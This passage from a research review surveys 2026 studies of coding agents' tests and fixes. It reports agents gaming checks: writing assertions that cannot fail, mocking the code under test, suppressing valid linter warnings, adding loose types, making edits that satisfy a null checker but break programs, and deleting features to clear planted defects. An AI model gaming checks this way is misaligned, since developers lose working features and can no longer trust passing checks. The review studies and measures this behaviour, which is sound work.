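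An agent can also remove every check from an existing test. Among the tests that pull requests modified, 0.79% lost their last check when an agent was involved, compared with 0.49% when none was. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in seven of them the agents' rate was clearly higher. Milanese and colleagues didn't inspect the cases, and in some of them the checks may only have been moved into a helper. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken existing tests more often than developers do.

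A second study gives a much worse impression. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched the lines that agents added to 86,156 test files for assertions, and sorted each file's additions by the strongest check they contained. Comparing a result with an expected value or checking for a particular error counted as strong, while checking only that a result exists counted as weak. In 80.2% of the files, the added lines contained only weak checks or none.

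That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based only on added lines. If an agent renames a function in a test file full of good assertions, the change counts as having none because it adds no new ones. New files avoid this problem because every line is an added line. Among new files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

Even the figures for new files are hard to reconcile with the 6.4% from Java. The choice of agent probably doesn't explain the gap, since Codex was also the most common agent in the Java study. Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. Milanese and colleagues looked at individual tests and accepted any assertion as a check, whereas Banik and colleagues required a strong assertion and included nearly every code file in a test folder, some of which may hold only helper code. Banik and colleagues'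 search also covered many languages, and the category it assigned matched the human label in 86.7% of a sample. Without a human comparison group, the 80.2% can't show that agents are worse than people.

*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the Java study's lead researchers, compared 6,582 pull requests involving agents with 3,122 human ones in four languages. It counted ten kinds of test smell, which are recognised signs of poor test design, before and after each change that touched tests. Four smells differed by more than chance would explain, but every effect size was negligible.

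One of the four, "unknown test", shows how averages can mislead. Smell detectors usually give this label to tests without assertions. Agent pull requests added an average of 4.1 of them, and human ones 1.9. But a single agent pull request added 7,624. If the average covers all 2,821 agent pull requests with tests, that one accounts for 2.7 of the 4.1, and without it the agents' average would be below the human one.

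Most smells concern how easy a test is to read and maintain, so two sets of tests with a similar number of smells don't necessarily catch the same bugs. A test with many unexplained assertions, for instance, has the "assertion roulette" smell but may catch bugs very well. The later Java study, which used a different detector, found only borderline differences in smells. These differences went in opposite directions for new and modified tests, and disappeared when the researchers compared individual tests.

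### Assertions that cannot fail

An assertion adds nothing if no plausible bug could make it false.

```python
def test_express_member():
    assert fee(12, True, True) is not None
```

The function `fee` either returns a number or crashes, so this assertion can never fail. A search for tests without assertions would miss this test. The same assertion could be useful for a function that returns `None` when it can't find a customer. Whether an assertion can fail depends on the code it tests, so assertions that can't fail are hard to count automatically.

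*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) sorts the assertions that agents wrote while working on programming tasks. Depending on the model, 15% to 20% were sanity checks, which look weak because they test only whether a value exists, is true, has a certain type or is a particular object. The agents' test files also contained more print statements than assertions. Printing helps an agent that reads the output during its session, but it can't make a later test run fail.

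In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classed 14.6% of the assertions in agents' Python tests as weak, against 11.9% in human-written tests. The difference is small and poorly measured. Their program didn't recognise the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use, and it found assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human-written files. Jhanglani and colleagues say this invalidates a direct comparison.

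Agents don't seem to be sparing with assertions. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found a median of two assertions in tests written entirely by agents and one in other tests, across nine TypeScript projects. Two assertions aren't necessarily better than one, since both could be as empty as the example above. The comparison also used each project's latest release, so it left out any agent-written tests that developers had already deleted.

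### Mocks in place of the code under test

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) illustrates a good use of mocks with a payment service that should try a charge up to three times, but only if the bank's system times out. A test can't make a real bank time out on demand, so it uses a mock of the bank and checks how the service reacts. Mocks become a problem when they replace the code the test is supposed to check.

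```python
def test_fee():
    with patch("shop.fee", return_value=23):
        assert shop.fee(12, True, True) == 23
```

Here `patch` replaces `fee` with a mock that always returns 23, and the assertion then compares 23 with 23. The real function never runs, so the test adds nothing to the coverage of `fee` and would pass whatever `fee` did. A test that mocks `fee` can still raise coverage elsewhere. For example, if it tests a `checkout` function that calls `fee`, it still runs the lines of `checkout`.

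*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) is the main study of mocks in agents' tests. Hora and Robbes started with 114,098 active GitHub repositories and kept the 2,168 that were mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contained settings or instruction files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. Of the 1,254,878 commits in these repositories in 2025, 48,563 named an agent as author or co-author, and the study counted these as agent commits. Hora and Robbes checked 500 of them by hand and found no attribution errors.

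To detect mocks, they collected the names of variables, functions and classes in the test code that each commit added or deleted. A name counted if it contained a word such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy". The word "patch" has many other meanings, so it counted only in the forms that Python uses to install a mock. They then discarded any name that also appeared in the deleted lines, because the commit might only have edited an existing mock. If any added name remained, they classified the commit as adding a mock. In a manual check of 100 such commits, 94 had added one.

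| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that add or change test files | 11,035 (23% of all) | 158,326 (13% of all) |
| Commits that add mocks to tests | 3,934 (36% of test commits) | 40,966 (26% of test commits) |

Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agent commits and 26% of other commits added mocks. The three main agents had similar rates, from 34% for Claude to 37% for Cursor. Among all commits, 8.1% of agent commits and 3.4% of other commits added mocks, but much of that gap is because agents touched tests more often.

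The gap shrinks when agents are compared with other contributors to the same repository. Hora and Robbes made this comparison because projects differ in how much they mock, and agents may do more of their work in projects that mock a lot. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits with new mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, with a negligible effect size. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, it was 36% against 28%, a small effect. They didn't adjust for commit size, and a commit that adds more test code has more chances to include a mock.

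The study also reports that agents use fewer kinds of stand-in. Of the 496 repositories where agents had added mocks, 32% had a "fake" (a simplified working version of a component) in at least one commit by an agent, while 57% had one in a commit by another contributor. The other contributors usually made more test commits in a repository, which may explain much of the difference because they had more opportunities to use each kind at least once.

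None of this shows that agents' tests are worse at detecting bugs. Hora and Robbes did not run any tests or plant any bugs, and they leave the quality of the tests to future work. They also count commits that add mocks without checking what the mocks replace. A commit that adds the useless test of `fee` above would count the same as one that adds a sensible test with a mocked bank, or one that adds fifty mocks. A harmless variable called `fake_weight` would also count as a mock, but a stand-in called `InMemoryBank` would not.

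Some mocks follow the project's own instructions. The instruction file of Home Assistant, a home automation project, tells agents to mock external services, and 61 of the 87 agent commits that changed its tests added mocks. The project browser-use gives the opposite instruction, with an exception for language models: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, two of which did not seem to fall under the exception. Explicit guidance on mocks is uncommon. Of the roughly 112,000 CLAUDE.md instruction files they found on GitHub, 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks.

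The Java study found no sign of heavier mocking. Comparing tests within the same project, Milanese and colleagues estimate that 0.80% of those added with an agent create a mock, against 0.94% of the others. The estimate is imprecise: the odds of creating a mock could be anywhere from 39% lower to 19% higher for tests added with an agent. It also excludes mocks shared by a group of tests. Java projects may use mocks differently from Python and JavaScript ones, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that if agents do tend to add more mocks in general, the effect is modest and varies between projects.

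Banik and colleagues looked for a narrower pattern, test code that checks only whether the program called a mock. They had classed such checks as weak, along with snapshots, which compare the output with a stored copy. When they reclassified both as strong, the share of weak cases changed by less than one percentage point, so test code that relies on these checks alone is rare. This count would miss the test that mocks `fee`, which they would class as strong because it contains an ordinary comparison of values. The number of agents' tests that mock the code they are meant to test is therefore unknown.

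### Expected values copied from the output

Suppose `fee` has the earlier mistake, a surcharge of 7 instead of 8. An agent writing a test for a heavy parcel can run the function, get 12 and use that as the expected value.

```python
def test_heavy_parcel():
    assert fee(12, False, False) == 12
```

The correct fee is 13, so the test asserts the wrong value. If a developer later fixes the surcharge, the test will fail, and the developer may conclude that the fix was wrong. This makes the test worse than one with no assertion, which would still pass after the fix.

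Copying the code's current output into a test can also be legitimate. Developers sometimes do this before restructuring old code so that they notice any accidental change. Such a test shows that behaviour has stayed the same, and it misleads only if people take it as evidence that the behaviour is right. Snapshot tests copy the output automatically, and at least make it clear that nobody worked out the expected value.

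Banik and colleagues cite an experiment by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), who found that assertions written by language models often capture what a program does instead of what it should do. None of the 2026 studies of agents' pull requests measured this. Counting assertions can't reveal it, because an expected value copied from the program's output looks like a correct one, and both would count as a strong check.

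To find copied values, a researcher needs to know what the code should have done. One way is to collect bugs that developers found later and look for agent-written tests that asserted the faulty result. Another is to give agents a written specification and code with a known bug, then check whether the expected values in their tests match the code's output or the specification.

### Excluded code and skipped tests

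If the only test of `fee` is `assert fee(12, True, False) == 26`, nothing tests the member discount. A comment that excludes the discount code from coverage measurement would hide this gap in the coverage report.

```python
    if member:  # pragma: no cover
        total -= 3
```

The comment raises line coverage from 88.9% to 100%.

None of the 2026 studies of agents' tests counts comments that exclude code from coverage. Agents plausibly add them, since human developers do and an agent can write such a comment as easily as any other line. Hora and Robbes already have 11,943 agent commits in Python projects, and searching them for new exclusion comments would be simpler than searching for mocks. Someone would still have to judge which exclusions were justified.

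*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* included skipped tests ("ignored tests") among its ten smells, but its agent figures for that smell match those for an unrelated smell in every column, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

More is known about deleted tests. In the Java study, pull requests involving an agent deleted and modified existing tests less often than human ones of the same size in the same project, and added new tests more often. Agents may still sometimes delete a test because it fails, but they don't routinely delete tests. Milanese and colleagues instead see a risk that outdated tests will pile up where agents do most of the work.

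### Whether the tests raise coverage

An agent writing tests only to raise coverage would write tests that run uncovered lines. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents' tests run such lines in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. For merged pull requests in which an agent had changed both code and tests, they ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes and compared how many of the agent's new lines of code ran.

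On average, the agents' tests raised coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 23 of 64 Java pull requests (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python ones (22.5%). In many of the Java pull requests, existing tests already ran every new line, so coverage could not rise. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain did add tests, but these tests ran none of the new lines that existing tests had missed.

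Writing tests that miss the new code doesn't look like gaming of the coverage figure, since such tests are a poor way to raise it. They may check older behaviour that the change could have broken, or the agent may have tried to test the new code and missed it. Error-handling code was especially neglected, and 81% of the new Python lines inside error-handling blocks were not run by any test.

Milanese and colleagues measured coverage in 95 of their Java repositories and detected no difference between agent and human contributions in how well the project's tests covered the changed production code. In pull requests that changed only tests, however, tests contributed with an agent ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, against 55.6% for human tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirmation. Yoshimoto and colleagues could measure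 coverage in just three projects, and the average change after an agent's commit was below 0.2 percentage points in each.

Tests can also raise coverage without reaching any new program code if a project includes its test files in the calculation, because nearly every line of a test runs when the test does. Suppose the tests run 500 of a program's 1,000 lines, and an agent adds 200 lines of tests that reach nothing new. If the test files count, coverage rises from 50% to 58.3% (700 of 1,200). In the Java study's data, which included test files, coverage of the whole codebase rose in 59.7% of agent pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 49.8% of human ones. Milanese and colleagues attribute most of this to the added test code. A project can prevent this effect by leaving test files out of the calculation.

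### Which human patterns agents share

| Pattern | Status in agents' code | What researchers have counted |
|---|---|---|
| Running code without checking the result | Shown, but less common than in human code in the best comparison | Tests without any check |
| Assertions that cannot fail | Plausible | Assertions that look weak |
| Mocking the code under test | Plausible | Mocks of any kind |
| Copying expected values from faulty output | Shown for language models in experiments, plausible for agents | Nothing in agents' pull requests |
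| Excluding testable code from the report | Plausible | Nothing |
| Skipping or deleting tests that fail | Plausible | Deletions for any reason, which are rarer than in human work |

"Shown" here means only that the pattern occurs, not that a coverage target caused it, because none of the studies of commits and pull requests recorded whether a project had one. Banik and colleagues had no access to the prompts behind the pull requests. Hora and Robbes searched instruction files for mentions of tests and mocks, but not of coverage. Milanese and colleagues suggest that strict automatic checks and instruction files might explain why agents behave so differently between projects, but they didn't test this.

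The team that Industrial Logic reviewed, the human case that most resembles gaming, was under heavy pressure to reach 85% coverage. Many of the agents in these studies may have faced no such pressure, so a low rate of empty tests among them doesn't predict what an agent will do when a gate blocks its change until coverage reaches a threshold. Agents are also changing quickly. Banik and colleagues' data end in July 2025 and the Java study's in April 2026, so newer agents may write better or worse tests than the ones studied.

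## Do coding agents silence linters and type checkers instead of fixing the code?

Coding agents sometimes clear warnings without fixing the code. The best evidence is of agents deleting the faulty code, along with the feature it belonged to, or making edits that satisfy a checker but break the program. Agents also add more loose types per pull request than people do, but the main comparison doesn't adjust for pull request size. There is very little reliable evidence on how often agents suppress warnings.

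Suppose a shop's website collects a parcel's weight as text and passes it to `fee`, which declares `weight` as a number.

```python
def quote(form: dict[str, str]) -> int:
    return fee(form["weight"], False, False)
```

A type checker correctly reports an error in the second line. Python can't compare the text `"12"` with the number 10, so the program crashes whenever a customer asks for a quote. Converting the text with `float(form["weight"])` fixes the crash. Three other edits also clear the error.

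| Edit | How it clears the warning | What happens to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the warning with the comment `# type: ignore` | The checker ignores errors on that line | Quotes still crash |
| Loosen the type by declaring `weight` as `Any` | The checker accepts every value for `weight` | Quotes still crash, and the checker now misses the same mistake in other calls |
| Delete `quote` | The checker has no code left to complain about | Nothing crashes, but customers can't get quotes |

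### Suppressed warnings

The broadest count of suppressions by agents comes from a weak source, an unsigned and undated web page called *code quality signals analysis*. It reports 2,283 suppressions across 4,656 agent sessions. Among 1,304 sessions with errors and a labelled outcome, it classes 71.6% as using a workaround, such as a comment that turns off the TypeScript checker or the linter ESLint, and 18.2% as fixing the problem properly.

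The page doesn't describe how workarounds were identified. A simple text search would also have counted old suppressions in files that the agent only read. Failed tests were the most common error, affecting 1,471 sessions, compared with 798 for type errors and 479 for lint errors. A suppression comment doesn't make a failing test pass, so some of the "workarounds" may have been unrelated to the error in that session.

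*Codified guidance is insufficient*, a web note about patterns in AI-generated code, describes a project called pollypm that contains 1,066 comments silencing a single rule of the Python linter Ruff. The rule flags code that catches every kind of error, as the empty test with `except Exception` did earlier. With these comments, the project can pass the check while breaking the rule hundreds of times. The note doesn't establish whether an agent or a developer added the comments. Some may be justified, since a program that must keep running may need to catch every error in its outermost loop.

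A better study would search the lines that agents add for new suppressions, compare agents with other contributors to the same projects, and check by hand what each suppression hides. Liargkovas and colleagues checked Java developers' suppressions by hand and found that 27% or 34% of them, depending on the type, hid a real problem. No comparable figure exists for agents in ordinary use.

### When suppression is the right response

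Before editing any code, *CodeCureAgent* decides whether a warning should be fixed. It considers whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix would break working code. If it concludes that the warning is a false alarm, it adds a suppression.

One of the warnings from the linter, SonarQube, was to remove a Java field that seemed unused. But the project used Lombok, a library that generates code from such fields, and other parts of the program relied on the generated code. Removing the field would have broken the program, and a later version of SonarQube makes an exception for this case.

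Another warning concerned a function called `compareNewerIsGreater`, which calls `compareNewerIsLower` with the two arguments in reverse order. SonarQube reported that the arguments might be the wrong way round, but the order was deliberate because it reverses the result of the comparison. An agent that changed the order would have made the function give the opposite answer. *CodeCureAgent* instead suppressed the warning with a short explanation that a reviewer can check.

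The agent judged 304 of 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects to be false alarms. One of its developers checked 100 of these by hand and agreed with 81. The other 19 were valid warnings that the agent had silenced. Silencing them fits the effect-based definition of metric gaming, although the agent had looked into each warning and given a reason. The hand-checked sample contained one warning for each rule, so it overrepresents rare rules, and the error rate for all 304 may differ from 19%. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and newer models may judge warnings better.

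The tool's automatic checks could not catch these mistakes because a suppression comment doesn't change how the program runs. The project still builds, the tests give the same results and the warning disappears. Of the 304 suppressions, 303 passed every check. A rule that flags every new suppression would catch the 19 bad ones but also flag the 81 good ones, and someone would still have to tell them apart.

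### Looser types

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript. Its `any` keyword works like Python's `Any`, so the checker allows almost any use of a value with that type. Using `any` can be reasonable for data whose form is known only when the program runs, but it can also make a type error disappear without changing what the program does.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) found that agents added `any` nine times as often as people, an average of 2.16 times per pull request compared with 0.24. The analysis covered 545 TypeScript pull requests by agents and 269 by people. A text search for changes to types had narrowed the initial 33,596 agent requests and 5,080 human requests to 1,083 and 655, from which a language model selected the final sample.

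This ratio is per request, not per line of code. If agents' requests contained nine times as much new code as people's, agents could add nine times as many `any` types without using them more freely. Lee and colleagues don't report an adjustment for size. They also found that agents used more of every other advanced type feature in the study, including features that make code safer. Agents' requests contained an average of 5.5 to 6.7 different features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people's. Larger requests, or tasks that involve more work on types, could produce this pattern. The share of new type annotations that are `any` would be a fairer measure.

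The number of uses of `any` also varies widely between requests. The reported effect size (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) is 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. A few requests with many uses of `any` therefore probably account for much of the total, and the ratio of nine doesn't describe a typical request.

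GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about 2.5 times for each removal. Some requests in the sample were meant to replace `any` with precise types, so these ratios depend partly on the tasks people gave each agent.

Agents were also more likely to use non-null assertions, which make the checker treat a value as not null, and type assertions, which make it treat a value as having a particular type. Like `any`, both bypass the checker but are legitimate when the programmer knows something that it can't infer.

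Lee and colleagues also report that reviewers accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and 25.3% of the human ones, and rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of the human ones. The remaining 11.6% of agents' requests and 72.1% of human ones had no decision, presumably because they were still open. Among requests with a decision, reviewers accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people. This suggests that reviewers may mind the loose types, even though the agents' overall acceptance rate was 1.8 times the human rate.

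Neither comparison shows how reviewers respond to `any`. Measuring that would require comparing similar requests with and without `any`. Lee and colleagues also warn that agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

The study also can't show why agents wrote `any`. Lee and colleagues suspected that agents use it to get past checks, but a finished pull request doesn't reveal whether the agent saw a type error first or wrote `any` from the start, perhaps out of habit. Agents' failure to find the right type is probably not the only reason, since in *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026), the coding assistant Aider filled in missing types in 12 Python projects with up to 84% accuracy.

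### Edits that satisfy the checker but break the program

An agent can also clear a warning without fixing the code by writing ordinary code that contains no suppression or loose type. Researchers need to run the program after the agent has finished to find these cases.

*LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (Karimipour, Joos and colleagues, 2025) compared two systems for fixing errors reported by NullAway, a checker that finds places where a Java program might crash because a value is null. The test set was the 1,119 errors that remained in 12 projects after another tool had added the type annotations it could infer. One system was mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent that could edit any file and rerun the build and the checker. The other was the paper's own system, NullRepair, which takes a model through a fixed series of decisions and shows it how the rest of the project handles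 the same value. Both used GPT-5.1.

| | mini-SWE-agent | NullRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cleared, out of 1,119 | 878 (78%) | 704 (63%) |
| Failing tests afterwards, out of 15,003 | 1,233 (8.2%) | 35 (0.2%) |
| Projects with failing tests, out of 12 | 8 | 2 |

The general agent cleared more errors than NullRepair but broke far more tests. The number of failing tests overstates the number of bad edits, since one mistake in central code can make hundreds of tests fail, and 628 of the agent's 1,233 failures came from a single project. Even so, the agent broke tests in four times as many projects as NullRepair.

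In one case, a method looked up a communication channel and returned null if the channel didn't exist. The agent made the method raise an error instead. This satisfied NullAway, because the method could no longer return null. But another part of the program created a new channel whenever the method returned null, so after the edit it crashed instead of creating one. In another case, null meant that a task's status had not been set. The agent gave every new task the default status "scheduled", which was wrong for some tasks.

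Three of the researchers also rated the edits for 75 errors without knowing which system had made each edit. They thought developers would probably accept 39% of NullRepair's edits and 24% of the agent's. These ratings are less reliable than the test results because the reviewers often disagreed at first and some of the edits came from their own system.

Judging from the reviewers' comments, 42 of the 75 errors were false alarms. NullRepair's edit was the best in 28 cases. In 21 of those, it had identified a false alarm and suppressed it, while the competing edits had changed code that didn't need changing. Banning suppressions in a project may therefore lead agents to make worse edits.

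### Deleted code

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents remove a defect by removing the feature that contains it. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects in five programming languages. Each pull request added a small feature. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain code or a requirement that every new command have a test. Others were ordinary bugs, such as renaming a function without updating the code that calls it.

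The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5 (small), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) or Claude Fable 5.1 (large). Each model worked on every pull request five times under each of three conditions, for 125 runs per model and condition.

- **Alone:** Wynter told the agent to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced.
- **Findings with the deletion check:** The agent received reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each report gave the location of a problem and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request had added, and the agent could make a second attempt if problems remained.
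- **Findings without the deletion check:** The agent received the same reports about defects, but none about removed files.

A run counted as "repaired" if all the planted defects were gone and every new file, except test files, still contained code. It counted as "feature removed" if the defects were gone but one of those files was missing or empty, or the agent had undone a rename that was itself the feature. The "defect gone" figure is the sum of the two. Wynter later checked whether the repaired code compiled and kept its feature.

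| Model | Condition | Defect gone | Feature removed | Repaired | Repaired and passed the later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Alone | 48 | 13 | 35 | 32 |
| Haiku | Findings, no deletion check | 108 | 19 | 89 | 67 |
| Haiku | Findings and deletion check | 114 | 7 | 107 | 86 |
| Sonnet | Alone | 90 | 31 | 59 | 57 |
| Sonnet | Findings, no deletion check | 121 | 29 | 92 | 87 |
| Sonnet | Findings and deletion check | 120 | 2 | 118 | 113 |
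| Fable | Alone | 100 | 44 | 56 | 56 |
| Fable | Findings, no deletion check | 125 | 17 | 108 | 106 |
| Fable | Findings and deletion check | 125 | 0 | 125 | 116 |

Working alone, Fable got rid of the defects in 100 of 125 runs, but in 44 of those 100 it removed the feature instead of repairing the code. The choice of measure changes which model looks better. Fable alone got rid of the defects more often than Sonnet alone (80% of runs to 72%), but Sonnet repaired the code slightly more often (47% to 45%).

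An agent working alone received no findings, so no warning prompted these deletions. The defect was usually in a new file, so deleting that file satisfied a literal reading of the instruction to fix any problems the change had introduced. Fable also removed the feature in 5 of its 25 runs on the five pull requests that Wynter included without planted defects. This looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to satisfy a checker.

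The removal counts give little reason to think that CodeAssure's findings caused the deletions. When agents received findings without the deletion check, removals rose only for Haiku, from 13 to 19. They stayed about the same for Sonnet (31 and 29) and fell from 44 to 17 for Fable. The instructions also differed between the conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the findings.

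Switching off the deletion check raised removals from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. The defect was gone in about as many runs either way, so with the check on, agents mostly rewrote the code instead of leaving the defect in place. The deletion check raised the rate of repairs that passed the later check by 15 percentage points for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 8 for Fable. Fable's gain could be due to chance, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile.

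Agents could still remove a feature while leaving its file in place. In two Python pull requests, the defect was an import that broke a rule about which parts of the program may depend on each other. In 21 runs, the agent cleared the defect by deleting a validator, the code that checked incoming data, and keeping the rest of the file. This removed the forbidden import, but the program no longer checked the data. The deletion check was on in eight of these runs.

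The agents couldn't compile code or run tests, which limits what we can conclude from the repair rates. Fifty of the 851 repairs Wynter examined, including some from a separate comparison with GitHub Copilot, didn't compile. All 50 were in Rust or C++, and an agent with a compiler might have corrected many of them. Wynter didn't run the projects' tests either, so a file that survived and compiled may still be broken.

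Wynter works for the company that develops CodeAssure and discloses this. Before the runs, Wynter specified how to detect each planted defect. The rules about emptied files and undone renames came after a review of scored outcomes, and rescoring every run with them changed nine runs from "repaired" to "feature removed". Wynter published the outcome of each run, but the agents' edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement. Wynter's conflict of interest least affects the finding about deletions by agents working alone, because those runs did not involve CodeAssure.

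CodeAssure also did better than the other tools it was compared with. Wynter had GitHub Copilot review the pull requests and passed its comments to Haiku and Sonnet. Counting only repairs that passed the later check, Haiku's repair rate was 32% and Sonnet's was 46%. The rates were 26% and 46% when the models worked alone, and 69% and 90% with CodeAssure. With Copilot's comments, Haiku and Sonnet removed the feature in 13 and 9 of 72 runs, respectively. Nine free analysis tools, tested without an agent, together found 8 of the 31 defects, while CodeAssure found at least part of each one. But CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke, whereas Copilot and the free tools ran without custom rules. The agents also had only one attempt at a repair with Copilot's comments, instead of two. The results mainly show the value of giving a checker the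 project's rules.

One Python pull request added a required argument to a function without updating four calls to it. The free linter Pylint found all four broken calls, but CodeAssure reported only one. Given CodeAssure's findings, Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs. CodeAssure then reported no remaining problems, although three calls were still broken. Working alone, Haiku had fixed the defect in all five runs.

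## What happens when a coding agent is told to lower complexity?

Coding agents that receive regular reports on overly complex functions rewrite most of those functions, and the complexity scores fall sharply. Much of the drop disappears if you count helper functions with a single caller as part of that caller, but some programs also end up with fewer decisions in total. There is little evidence so far that lower complexity makes the next agent to work on the code more likely to succeed.

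### The erosion index

The erosion index measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Each function *f* has a complexity mass,

mass(*f*) = *C*(*f*) × √*L*(*f*),

where *C* is its cyclomatic complexity and *L* its number of lines of code. The square root limits the influence of length, so that a function four times as long has only twice the mass. The index is then

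erosion = (total mass of functions with *C* above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has one function with 64 lines and a complexity of 12, and another with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Their masses are 12 × 8 = 96 and 4 × 4 = 16. Only the larger function is above the limit, so the erosion index is 96/112, or 0.86.

If a developer splits the larger function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, no function is above the limit and the index falls to 0. But the two new functions still contain all 11 original decisions, 5 in one and 6 in the other. The index can also fall without any change to the complex function. Adding ten more functions like the small one to the original program lowers it from 0.86 to 0.35 (96/272). So a lower index shows that complexity is less concentrated, but the program may not be any simpler.

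### How complexity builds up

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint the agent writes a program from a specification, and at each later one it extends the program to meet new requirements. Every checkpoint starts a new session in which the agent has its earlier files but no memory of writing them. Hidden tests check only what the program does, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

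Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, which covered 15 models. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read command-line options, while the last read them by hand, with a pair of branches for each of seven options.

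```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

One shared helper could have handled all seven options, but the agent never wrote one.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion in 473 open-source Python repositories and found an average of 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories where they could measure a trend. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the agents were writing new programs in a few large steps, and their standard prompt asked for a program that met the specification and added, "That is all you need to do."

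A second prompt asked three OpenAI models for cleaner code. It banned functions that do too much and discouraged heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and "a ton of helper methods". Average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex. The prompt mainly lowered erosion at the first checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4's code improved between then and the last checkpoint. The share of checkpoints at which every test passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, mostly because of GPT 5.5.

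The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, but newer models still seem to have the problem. In the experiment described next, GPT-6 Luna's programs for this benchmark ended with an average erosion of 0.70, even though the model received frequent reminders to write maintainable code.

### Complexity reports during the work

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested a more persistent kind of instruction in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. Each time an agent changed code, a tool measured the changed functions and gave the agent a short report before it continued. The complexity report listed every changed function with a complexity above 6 and included an instruction to reduce it to 6 or lower. The coverage report listed changed functions containing new or edited lines that the agent's own tests didn't run. The experiment compared five conditions.

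| Condition | Message after a change to the code |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder only | General advice on readable, testable and maintainable code |
| Complexity | The same advice and the complexity report |
| Coverage | The same advice and the coverage report |
| Both | The same advice and both reports |

The reminder-only condition is a control, since any frequent message about code quality might change how an agent works. The reminder already included advice to simplify nested conditions and move distinct tasks into clearly named helpers, so comparing it with the complexity condition shows what the report added.

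Four models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) worked under every condition on three Python benchmarks. In Commit0, agents rebuilt 25 libraries from their specifications. They also attempted 35 SlopCodeBench problems and 35 SWE-EVO tasks, where they had to update an existing project to its next release. The table shows the erosion index at the end of the Commit0 and SlopCodeBench runs.

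| Model | Commit0: reminder only | Commit0: change with complexity report | SlopCodeBench: reminder only | SlopCodeBench: change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

All eight reductions were larger than chance would explain. On SlopCodeBench, the complexity report removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder, and average erosion was at most 0.022 at every checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues' prompt for cleaner code had a much weaker effect, and erosion mostly kept rising after it.

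The effect was small on SWE-EVO, where most of the final code existed before the agent started. The complexity report lowered erosion by 0.003 to 0.011, from an average starting level of 0.330, and the reduction was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

The reminder alone lowered erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.13 to 0.38 compared with no message. Haiku had the largest drop, which left little for the complexity report to improve. On Commit0, the reminder clearly helped only Haiku and Luna. General advice can therefore be enough for some models and tasks, while others respond much more to a list of specific functions.

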